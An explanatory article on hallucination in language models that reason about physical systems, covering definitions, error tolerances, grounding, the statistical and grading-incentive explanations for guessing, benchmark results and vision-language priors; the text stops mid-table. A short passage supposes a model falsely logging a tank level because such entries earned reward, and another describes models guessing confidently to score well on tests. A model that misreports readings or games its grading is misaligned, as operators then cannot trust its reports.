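# Hallucination in language models that reason about the physical world, and how grounding methods try to reduce it

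## What counts as a hallucination about a physical system

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a claim that a system presents as fact although the available evidence does not support it. A familiar example is a chatbot inventing a citation or a quotation. Engineers now connect language models, the kind of program behind these chatbots, to sensors, cameras, machines and robots, where the invented detail may be the pressure in a pipe or the position of a valve. Real-world inference means drawing a conclusion about the state, causes or future of a physical system from readings, images, records or text. Unlike the answer to a general-knowledge question, the right answer can change from minute to minute, so a model cannot have learned it in advance.

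A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. Developers then usually train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. A user supplies a prompt, which may contain a question, instructions and data. The model generates its reply one token at a time, adding each token to the text before computing the next, and this basic procedure has no step that compares the reply with the world. A vision-language model works similarly but also accepts images or video.

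A language model that judges a physical system is one part of a chain that runs from sensor to model to claim to decision. Suppose the gauge on a water tank reads 2.1 m. A small program writes the reading into a prompt, the model replies that the water stands at 2.1 m and that the pump can stay off, and a controller leaves the pump off. The chain often loops back, because the decision changes what the sensor reads next. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines its field by that loop, as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world under continuous feedback. *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025), a survey, divides the same chain into the four stages named in its title.

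An error partway through a chain of AI agents can be hard to spot later. In *GridAnchor*, a study of a program that checks agents' claims about power grids, Bahi and Masrur (2026) point out that each agent treats the others' outputs as if they were measurements. These outputs are numbers with no stated uncertainty.

### The Penetrative AI proposal

The idea of using general-purpose language models in this way goes back to *Penetrative AI* by Xu, Han and colleagues (2023). They conjectured that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing had learned enough about the world to interpret sensor data directly, which traditionally takes a human expert or a purpose-built model with plenty of labelled data. They distinguished the idea from embodied AI, which is mostly about robots, because a model can apply its general knowledge to sensors or actuators without having a body.

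They tried it at two levels. At the first level, ordinary software processes the signal and the model receives only text. A phone's accelerometer can produce 6,000 numbers in ten seconds, and Android's built-in step detector reduces them to a phrase such as "step count: 5/min". The prompt also gave the number of satellites the phone detected, their average signal quality and the names of nearby WiFi networks. On 165 recordings, ChatGPT-4 distinguished moving from stationary users every time. It distinguished indoors from outdoors in 88% of cases, and in 94% once the prompt included some expert knowledge and a worked example. Once, it inferred from the network names that the user was probably in a shopping mall in Hong Kong.

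At the second level, the model received five seconds of an electrocardiogram as 360 raw numbers and had to find the tall spikes that mark heartbeats. When the prompt only described such a spike, ChatGPT-4's heart rate estimates were off by about 82 beats per minute on average. A step-by-step procedure and one worked example reduced the error to 1.56 beats, lower than that of any of the five conventional algorithms on the same five-second windows (the best had an error of 3.60). But a second worked example raised the error to 4.80, and the best conventional algorithm reached 0.37 when given 30 seconds of signal.

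Those models are obsolete, so we can learn little about current ones from the exact figures. The assumption behind the proposal remains more relevant, as do the doubts about it. Xu and colleagues warned that some models may lack the common-sense knowledge their method needs. *A Survey of Foundation Models for IoT* (2025), which covers the Internet of Things (networks of connected devices), adds that hallucination is a particular problem in this domain because developers rarely train language models on sensor data. *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* (2026) credits the 2023 concept and concludes from later work that software often has to turn numerical readings into something closer to language before a model can interpret them reliably.

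In the heart-rate experiment, Xu and colleagues recorded a "hallucination" whenever a model failed to produce any heartbeat positions. By that definition, ChatGPT-4 never hallucinated on the five-second windows, even with the prompt that left its heart-rate estimate off by 82 beats per minute. Most people would use the word for the wrong heart rate, not for the missing answer.

### Support and truth

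Even authors who use "hallucination" for bad answers apply two different tests, whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the claim is true. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, calls a claim that fails the first test "unfaithful" and one that fails the second "nonfactual". In its example, a summary stating that water is odorless is true but unfaithful if the original passage states that water has a smell.

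The tank yields all four combinations. In each of them the gauge reads 2.1 m.

| | The gauge supports the claim | The gauge does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | The water stands at 2.1 m and the model reports 2.1 m. | The gauge has stuck, the water stands at 1.4 m and the model happens to report 1.4 m. |
| **The claim is false** | The gauge has stuck, the water stands at 1.4 m and the model reports 2.1 m. | The water stands at 2.1 m and the model reports 1.4 m. |

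A claim that is true and supported by the evidence is clearly not a hallucination, and one that is false and unsupported clearly is. If a claim is supported but false, the model reasoned properly from the evidence it had, and the remedy is to replace the gauge or add a second one. A claim that is true but unsupported is a lucky guess, and an operator who relied on it would have no reason to expect the next guess to be right.

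There is some evidence on how often such guesses are correct, but it comes from text summaries rather than physical systems. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three annotators mark every unsupported span in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems and by the journalists themselves. More than 70% of the summaries contained unsupported material, and over 90% of the additions with no basis in the article were wrong. Modern models would presumably do much better on both measures. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions because a good summary may draw on background knowledge. One system, for example, correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016 although the article never gave the year. That policy is reasonable for news, where the added fact doesn't change and a reader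 can look it up, but it is a poor one for the level of a tank, which can change.

The support test also suits physical systems better because people can apply it before they act. The operator can compare the claim with the gauge reading while still trying to find out the true level. Whether the tank overflows still depends on the true level, and several studies of physical systems do test claims against true values, usually in simulations where those values are recorded.

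"Evidence" should include more than the gauge. Suppose the pump log shows that a third of the water has left since Monday, but the gauge has not moved. A model that combined the two and reported 1.4 m would have good support, and the top-right cell would no longer be a guess. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a test of models that describe images, sensibly allows a model to say that a street is in Paris when the Eiffel Tower stands in the background, but counts it as a hallucination to say that a generic tropical beach is in Thailand. Its definition covers any answer that is inaccurate or "more specific than it should be". By the same standard, a model that reports 2.137 m from a gauge with one decimal place has invented the last two digits.

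Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to avoid the choice between the tests. They argue that every definition assumes a reference world that fixes what is true, a view (the part of that world the model can observe) and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. A reply is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world. A model that repeats the reading of a stuck gauge is therefore hallucinating if the reference is the water itself, but not if it is the gauge record. Making researchers name their reference is useful and explains a good deal of apparent disagreement, but it does not remove the choice between the tests. Liu and colleagues mark a claim that the reference cannot settle as "unknown" and do not automatically count it as a hallucination. If the tank has no thermometer and the model says the water is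 at 14 °C, the claim is unknown when the gauge record is the reference. Under the support test it is a hallucination, which seems the right verdict for anyone running equipment.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The invented temperature and the misreported level are different kinds of failure. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source the model was working from, and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor contradict it. One of its examples comes from turning tables into prose, a task quite close to reading sensors. The table gives a basketball team 18 wins and 5 losses. A report that gives the record as 18–4 contains an intrinsic hallucination. The statement that the team has won two straight games may well be true, but it is extrinsic because the table has no information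 about winning streaks. For the tank, reporting 1.4 m when the gauge reads 2.1 m is intrinsic, and reporting 14 °C when there is no thermometer is extrinsic.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), whose co-author Ziwei Ji led the earlier survey, redefines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Under this definition, a model whose training ended in 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but not hallucinating. If a model reads a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and answers "Paris" when asked what the document says, it is right about the world but hallucinating intrinsically, because its answer contradicts the document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses the terms in a similar way. Fraunhofer IKS's *LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability*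 nearly reverses them, using "extrinsic" for misreporting information that someone supplied and "intrinsic" for errors that arise inside the model.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that comparing results across the existing benchmarks partly compares definitions of hallucination instead of methods. For physical systems, the older, source-based definition works best. Training data cannot contain tonight's water level, so checking a claim about that level against the training data cannot show whether the claim is correct.

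### How wrong is wrong

Unlike a claim about who won an election, a claim about a length can rarely be judged simply right or wrong. If the water stands at 2.104 m, "2.1 m" is strictly false but good enough in practice, so any count of hallucinations about physical quantities needs a tolerance, the largest error still treated as correct for the purpose at hand.

Bahi and Masrur write this down explicitly. A claim, for them, consists of the agent that makes it, a kind of quantity, a location, a time and a value *v*. With *v*\* for the value that physically occurred, the claim is a hallucination if

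|*v* − *v*\*| > ε,

where the tolerance ε depends on the kind of quantity: 0.01 of the nominal value for a voltage, 5 percentage points for the charge of a battery, 10% of a device's rating for power. This is a truth test, since it compares the claim with what happened and not with what the agent had to go on.

They then recounted with every tolerance halved and doubled, using the same forecasts. At the nominal setting, 0.463% of their forecasting agent's claims about electrical load were hallucinations. Halving the tolerance raised the figure to 3.315%, about seven times as high, and doubling it lowered the figure to 0.016%, nearly 30 times lower. Large errors are much rarer than small ones, so a modest change in tolerance changes the rate by a large factor. The rate also depends on whether claims or messages are counted. At the nominal setting, 17.3% of the forecaster's messages contained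 a hallucinated load claim, because every message holds a claim for each monitored point of the grid.

A hallucination rate for a physical quantity means very little without a stated tolerance, which should depend on how the quantity will be used. If the pump only has to start when the water level is below 1.5 m, a model that reports 2.2 m instead of 2.1 m does no harm. But if the overflow pipe is at 2.15 m, the same 10 cm error implies that the tank is overflowing when it is not. The support test also needs a tolerance, which can be no tighter than the accuracy of the gauge.

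### Errors that are not hallucinations

Many wrong statements about physical systems have causes other than hallucination, the simplest of which is sensor noise. If a gauge's reading fluctuates between 2.08 m and 2.12 m over still water, the model will sometimes receive a slightly wrong number, and if it repeats that number, it is reporting its input accurately.

Forecasts are harder to classify. Suppose the model predicts from a month of consumption records that the level will fall to 1.8 m by morning, but a neighbour fills a swimming pool and it falls to 1.3 m. Bahi and Masrur treat an error within the tolerance as ordinary forecast error or measurement noise, and any larger error as a hallucination. That rule is easy to apply, but it would label this forecast a hallucination even though the records supported it. The support test depends on whether the records justified the forecast and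 whether the model presented it as a forecast or as a fact, regardless of the size of the error.

In a false data injection attack, an intruder alters measurements before they reach the model, so the prompt might give a tank's level as 2.1 m while the tank runs dry. If the model repeats that figure, the error comes from its input, as it would with a stuck gauge. Tampering and hallucination can also occur together, since a model may misreport readings that an intruder has already altered.

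Liu and colleagues also separate out planning errors, in which the model understands the situation but chooses a bad action. An agent (a model that acts over several steps) might correctly report a tank's level as 2.1 m and then open the inlet valve even though the tank is nearly full. Preventing this error requires better planning, because the reading was already correct.

Lying is the hardest related failure to distinguish from hallucination. A model lies, in the sense used here, when it has the right information but outputs something else. For example, a model rewarded in training for keeping a tank's level above 2 m might log 2.1 m when the reading in its prompt is 1.4 m. It may have misread the prompt, or it may have represented the correct value internally and written the false one because such entries had earned reward. The log entry is the same in both cases and fails the support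 test either way. The two causes need different remedies, though, because clearer evidence helps only if the model misread the prompt.

A confident guess falls between a hallucination and a lie. It differs from a lie because the model does not have the right answer to withhold. Liu and colleagues describe models that may register their own uncertainty but whose training or prompt pushes them to sound sure, and they class this as an incentive error, not a hallucination. The distinction is useful for tracing causes, but it is hard to apply from the output alone. The support test counts a guess presented as fact as a hallucination because it lacks support, whatever produced it.

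### Two meanings of grounding

The usual remedy is called grounding, a word that also has two meanings. In engineering, grounding a model means tying its claims to evidence about the world, such as measurements, documents, simulations or physical laws. Examples include putting the gauge reading in the prompt and rejecting a claim that the tank gained water while the inlet was shut.

The older meaning of "grounding" comes from the philosophy of mind. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a formal system could have meanings intrinsic to the system, rather than meanings supplied by the people who interpret it. Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to other entries. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes the proposed solution, in which sensory impressions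 first produce picture-like representations, which the mind then reduces to categories. These categories anchor a basic set of words, which can be combined to supply the rest of the language.

Researchers disagree about whether training on text alone could ever provide this. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that text is made of symbols and is as ungrounded as they are, so more of it does not help. Defenders of text-only training can reply that the people who wrote the text had seen and carried water, so the patterns in their writing indirectly reflect the world. They can add that Harnad's own scheme lets most words get their meaning through other words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also notes that his argument was aimed only at symbolic AI, the rule-based programs of the time, whereas language models are neural networks. His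 conclusion therefore does not automatically apply to them.

The strict side can answer that second-hand meaning still has to start somewhere. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad separates direct grounding through the senses and movement from indirect grounding through words. The dispute is over whether a system can have indirect grounding without any direct grounding of its own. Good performance does not settle this, because the strict side holds that a system could produce all the right sentences without their meaning anything to it. Others doubt that the question is well posed. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) argues that the symbol grounding problem inherits a mistaken view of symbols, and notes that the AI researcher Luc Steels had declared it solved.

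Engineers do not have to wait for the outcome, because either kind of grounding can occur without the other. A script that copies 2.1 m from the gauge into a log understands nothing, but its entry is fully grounded in the engineering sense. A person who knows what water is can still state the tank's level without having looked, and that statement is not grounded in the engineering sense.

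## Why training leaves models guessing

Language models often state values that they had no way of learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation, which combines a statistical argument with one about incentives. The statistical argument is that a model that fits its text well during pretraining, the first stage of training, will also produce falsehoods even if every sentence in that text is true, and that the minimum rate of these falsehoods can be calculated. Later training could teach the model to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the evidence is insufficient. But most tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for abstaining, so a model that guesses gets a better score.

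The statistical argument began with *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* by Kalai and Vempala (2024). One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People often write such sentences, so a model that predicts text well must give them a fair amount of probability in total. But no rule determines who ate what, so almost any such sentence the model makes up will be false. A model that predicts text well will therefore produce some false statements when it generates text.

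### From writing to classifying

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. They divide all plausible strings of text into valid strings, *V*, and errors, *E*. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are drawn uniformly at random from *E*. The test-taker labels each item valid or invalid.

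Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every string. The rule is to label a string valid if its probability exceeds 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. For every base model (a model fresh from pretraining), Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of the validity test that it gets wrong. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to strings above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

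The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a classifier can make. The first is to label an error valid because the model gave it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Each such error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the validity test, but the model writes it with probability at least 1/|*E*|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The second mistake is to label a valid string invalid because the model gave it too little probability. A calibrated model puts as much total probability on the strings below the threshold as the training distribution does. There are few valid strings, and each one below the threshold holds at most 1/|*E*|, so they account for very little of that probability and the rest must go to errors.

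We can check the inequality on a single birthday. Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, one valid and 364 errors. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date invalid. It is wrong only about the valid date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

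If the model always replies "I don't know", and this counts as valid, it makes no errors. The inequality allows this because the model gives probability 1 to a reply that never occurs in the training text, where people always gave a date, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. A model can avoid errors on facts it could not learn, but only by being badly calibrated.

Pretraining discourages this miscalibration because it minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p* over the training text, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each piece. If the strings above the threshold had too much or too little probability in total, scaling their probabilities by a constant would lower the loss, so δ should be close to zero at a minimum of the loss. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining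 and less so after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear once

To get a number out of the inequality, we need to know how often the model would fail the validity test. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues show that counting the training data gives an estimate. Their theorem assumes the following:

- Each prompt has one correct answer, which nature picks uniformly at random from a fixed set, independently of all other prompts.
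- There is only one way to write each answer, and "I don't know" is also a valid reply.
- For each prompt, the training text gives the correct answer with some fixed probability and otherwise "I don't know". It contains no false answers.
- The training data are *N* independent examples, and later prompts come from the same distribution.

The singleton rate is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by *N*. Its use rests on an estimate by Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953 in a paper on animal species. If a naturalist has recorded 100 birds and 10 of them are the only one of their species on the list, roughly 10% of further sightings should be of species not yet on the list.

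If a model trains on ten sentences about birthdays, with four giving Ana's, four giving Ben's, and one each for Carla's and Dev's, the singleton rate (the share of sentences about people mentioned only once) is 2/10. About 20% of later questions should therefore be about people who do not appear in the training text at all. A calibrated model answers those questions with a date as often as the training text does, which here is always, and it is wrong 364 times out of 365. Its overall error rate is about 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%. The errors are about the people missing from the training text. The model could memorise Carla's and Dev's birthdays, and those two matter only for estimating how many questions will be about missing people.

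Ten sentences are of course far too few for a reliable estimate, and the theorem includes a term for this. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt allows. Keep the singleton rate at 20%, with 364 wrong dates and δ = 0. With 10,000 examples the third term is 0.90, and the bound is useless. With a million examples the minimum error rate is 7.7%, and with 100 million it is 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate in this last case is at most 20.1%, again with 99% probability, so there is little room to improve the bound.

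Kalai and Vempala point out that this result does not explain why models invent references to published articles, because the title of a real article usually appears in many places. It also does not explain mistakes about systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, since a model can learn the rule. Models make both kinds of mistake, so these must have other causes. Kalai and colleagues list several, including models that fit the task poorly, questions unlike anything in training, and falsehoods in the training text.

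### The reading of one particular meter

No training text contains this evening's tank level, so a model that can't read the gauge can only abstain or guess.

The theorem does not quite fit this case, because tank levels are not uniformly random and the question comes from outside the period that the training text covers. If an operator usually keeps the tank about two-thirds full, a model that has learned this might guess 2.1 m and be right on, say, 30% of evenings. That is much better than one in 365, but still too unreliable for running a pump. If the model presents the guess as a reading, the guess is a hallucination even when it is right.

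The theory does explain why a base model would guess instead of abstaining. The model learns to abstain about as often as the writers of its training text did. Logbooks, manuals and textbook problems are full of sentences that give a water level, and people rarely write down that they did not look. A well-calibrated base model continuing the words "The water stands at" will therefore produce a number.

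Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a source in its prompt, since a program could compare each statement with the source and discard those that conflict. If the prompt gives a reading of 2.1 m and the model reports 1.4 m, the error needs another explanation. But access to a source does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a search fails to produce a confident answer, and the same would be true when a sensor is offline.

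### Why grading rewards guessing

The bound does not prevent developers from training a base model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They think models keep guessing after further training because developers select them for their results on tests, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank.

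Suppose a model is 30% sure that the tank stands at 2.1 m. Under exam grading, it can expect 0.3 points for giving that answer and 0 for abstaining. Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining at any confidence above zero.

The remedy they propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, while a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with confidence *p* can then expect

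*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

points for answering. This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For the model that is 30% sure:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for guessing | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exam grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | 0 |

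(The September 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Some national exams already penalise wrong answers, as do many tests designed to detect hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want the same penalties in the mainstream tests that developers compete on, because a model that does well on a few specialised tests by abstaining will still lose ground on all the others. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but they suspect that "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

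They concede that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm a mistake does, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the application. This is much less of a problem for the operator of a particular plant. If acting on a wrong level would do about nine times as much harm as acting on a right one would do good, the threshold should be 0.9, and the operator can put that in the prompt. The model will then abstain at the right times only if its confidence is accurate. A model that is wrongly 95% sure of the level will answer at every threshold in the table.

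### Objections and evidence

According to both papers, hallucination is not inevitable, although several authors have argued that it is and the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper may seem to imply it. The bound applies to models that are calibrated in the required sense, and developers can use later training to give up some of that calibration in exchange for fewer errors.

The definition of hallucination is also disputed, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) noted. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), writing about regulation and evaluation in general, object to treating hallucination only as a failure to produce correct facts, because fluent and persuasive text can mislead in ways that accuracy checks miss. Kalai and colleagues accept part of this. They admit that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores the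 size of an error, but defend it as better than a scheme with no place for "I don't know". Ignoring the size of an error is a serious problem for physical quantities, because a level that is wrong by 10 cm would incur the same penalty as one that is wrong by 2 m.

The incentive argument also has a gap in its evidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that guessing maximises the score on an exam-style test, but it does not show how strongly such tests shape the models that companies release. It also reports no experiment in which a change of grading reduced hallucination. In a talk on the work, co-author Santosh Vempala described it as "entirely theoretical".

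*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Song and colleagues changed the reward in reinforcement learning to encourage the reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. The model hallucinated less on those questions and did as well as before on solvable ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a companion article to the paper, reports results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions, compared with 1% for the older o4-mini. A developer can therefore change the abstention rate greatly, but comparing two finished products doesn't show which part of the training changed it.

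### How much current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs it. At launch, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Models have to answer from memory, without search or other tools. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in the scheme above.

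Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20, its hallucination rate is 50%, although only 20% of its responses were wrong.

Current models differ by more than a factor of ten on this measure. The figures for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

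| Model | Developer | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum effort) | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |

A model can know a lot and still have a high hallucination rate. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions answered correctly. Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly and has a net score of 67, so it must be wrong on about 12% of questions. It therefore gives a wrong answer to about 12 of every 21 questions it doesn't answer correctly, a hallucination rate of about 57%. Conversely, LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%, and a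 model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%. Anyone choosing a model therefore needs to know both its accuracy and its hallucination rate.

Rates have fallen since the benchmark began, but unevenly. In the original paper, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of questions correctly and had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%, respectively. In April 2026 the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis list was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the older figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table. A new release does not always improve on the last. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported in September that hallucinations had fallen significantly with that model. Two months later a Chinese technology article, 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), reported that they had increased with GPT-6.2.

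AA-Omniscience is one of the nine tests in the firm's Intelligence Index, so a developer can now move up a prominent ranking by reducing wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, although one test in nine is a modest share.

The benchmark tests only what a model remembers, so it does not directly measure how a model handles sensor data. The closest equivalent in a plant is a missing reading, where the model must also choose between abstaining and guessing. It is reasonable to expect a model that guesses in one situation to guess in the other, but the benchmark does not test this. Skill at physical tasks does not guarantee that a model will avoid guessing either, since GPT-6.2 Astra also had the top score, 79, on the firm's preview test of how well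 language models understand, plan and act in the real world.

### Reasoning and factual guessing

In 2025 the evidence mostly suggested that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, guess more than other models. Wang and colleagues reviewed research published up to the end of June that year and found that studies using fact tests such as SimpleQA and TriviaQA consistently reported higher hallucination rates in reasoning models. Song and colleagues found that reasoning models were also worse at recognising questions that have no answer, as did Kirichenko and colleagues.

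Researchers have proposed various causes. Lu and colleagues found more hallucinations in longer chains of reasoning. Yao and colleagues blamed incomplete training. In their tests, models trained with both supervised examples and reinforcement learning did better on factual questions, while models trained with only one of these methods hallucinated severely. Other researchers in the survey identified reinforcement learning as a contributor when it rewards only the final outcome, as we would expect from the incentive argument.

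The statistical argument helps explain why reasoning is useful for some questions and not others. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" hide the individual letters from the model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. But reasoning cannot recover a birthday that was never in the training text, or the level of a tank whose gauge the model cannot read. In such cases, extra steps may only give the model more opportunities to justify a guess.

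Later models show that reasoning does not have to increase guessing. Both OpenAI models in the SimpleQA comparison are reasoning models, yet one abstained on about half of the questions and the other almost never did. Gemini 4 Argon had its 4% rate with reasoning at the highest available setting. Gemini 4 Carbon may still show the older pattern, since its rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. One model at two settings is weak evidence, but it is a reason to measure abstention at the effort level a system will use.

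## When expectation overrides observation

A model can also get a fact wrong when its input contains the evidence. Suppose a camera watches the inlet of the water tank. The valve opens but a blockage keeps the pipe dry, and the model reports that water is flowing in. The model is reporting what usually happens when a valve opens. This contradicts the video, so the claim is an intrinsic hallucination under the source-based definition.

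A model's prior is what it expects before it processes the evidence. The prior is usually right; for example, most open valves let water through. An ordinary test therefore cannot distinguish a model that uses the video from one that relies on its prior, so researchers have to find or make scenes in which the video contradicts the prior.

### How an image reaches the language model

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design of a vision-language model. A vision encoder, itself a neural network, turns patches of the picture into tokens, which in this case are lists of numbers rather than pieces of words. Another component converts these tokens into the form the language model uses for text and joins them to the question in one sequence. The language model then generates its reply as it does for text alone. For a video, software first picks a limited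 number of frames, often 16.

A model can lose the decisive evidence at several points. The chosen frames may miss the moment that matters, or the encoder may lose a narrow gap between two objects. Even if the image tokens contain the gap, the language model computes each word from both the whole sequence and regularities it learned in training. In the training data, a ball that rolls towards dominoes nearly always knocks them over, so the model may still generate a description of them falling.

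Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, found a formula that predicts the outcome of such conflicts fairly well. They gave four small models a text passage and an image that supported different answers, such as a passage about a grey sky and a photograph of a blue one. They then blurred the image, replaced words in the passage, or did both. The formula is

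log-odds of the text's answer = β<sub>T</sub>*e*<sub>T</sub> + β<sub>V</sub>*e*<sub>V</sub> + π<sub>0</sub>.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. The term *e*<sub>T</sub> measures how far the text alone moves the model, and *e*<sub>V</sub> measures the same for the image. The two β are weights, and π<sub>0</sub> is the model's preference when it is given neither source. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with at most one degraded source, then used the formula to predict the cases where both were degraded. It accounted for 80–86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in the fourth.

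A made-up example shows how a prior can outweigh visual evidence. Suppose there is no text passage, the weight on the image is 1, and the model's prior odds are 50 to 1 that a ball rolling towards dominoes will topple them. If what it extracts from the video favours a miss by 10 to 1, the final odds are still 5 to 1 that the dominoes fell. The answer would reverse if a clearer view favoured a miss by 500 to 1, or if the prior odds were only 5 to 1. We therefore can't tell from the wrong answer alone whether the model extracted too little from the video or had too strong a prior.

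### PriorPair

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Priors to Perception*, tested for this failure with PriorPair, a set of 828 matched video pairs, of which 168 are for testing. The two videos in a pair show much the same scene, but events unfold as expected in only one. The videos last 4 seconds on average. The researchers took the ordinary videos from existing collections and made the counterparts by reordering frames, erasing objects or generating new footage. Three experts reviewed every pair.

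In 626 pairs, the altered video shows something impossible, and the model must judge whether the video is physically valid. In the other 202, both videos are possible, but an expected event does not occur in one of them, and the model must say whether it occurred. These 202 pairs more closely match industrial use, because a working camera never records an impossible event but may well record a valve that opens without effect.

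| Category | Example of the unexpected video | Test pairs | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken continuity | A car on a straight road jumps back and forth | 17 | 18% | 12% |
| Reversed cause and effect | A cup lies in pieces before anyone throws it | 17 | 18% | 35% |
| Existence | A basket covers a ball, and the table is empty when it lifts | 9 | 0% | 0% |
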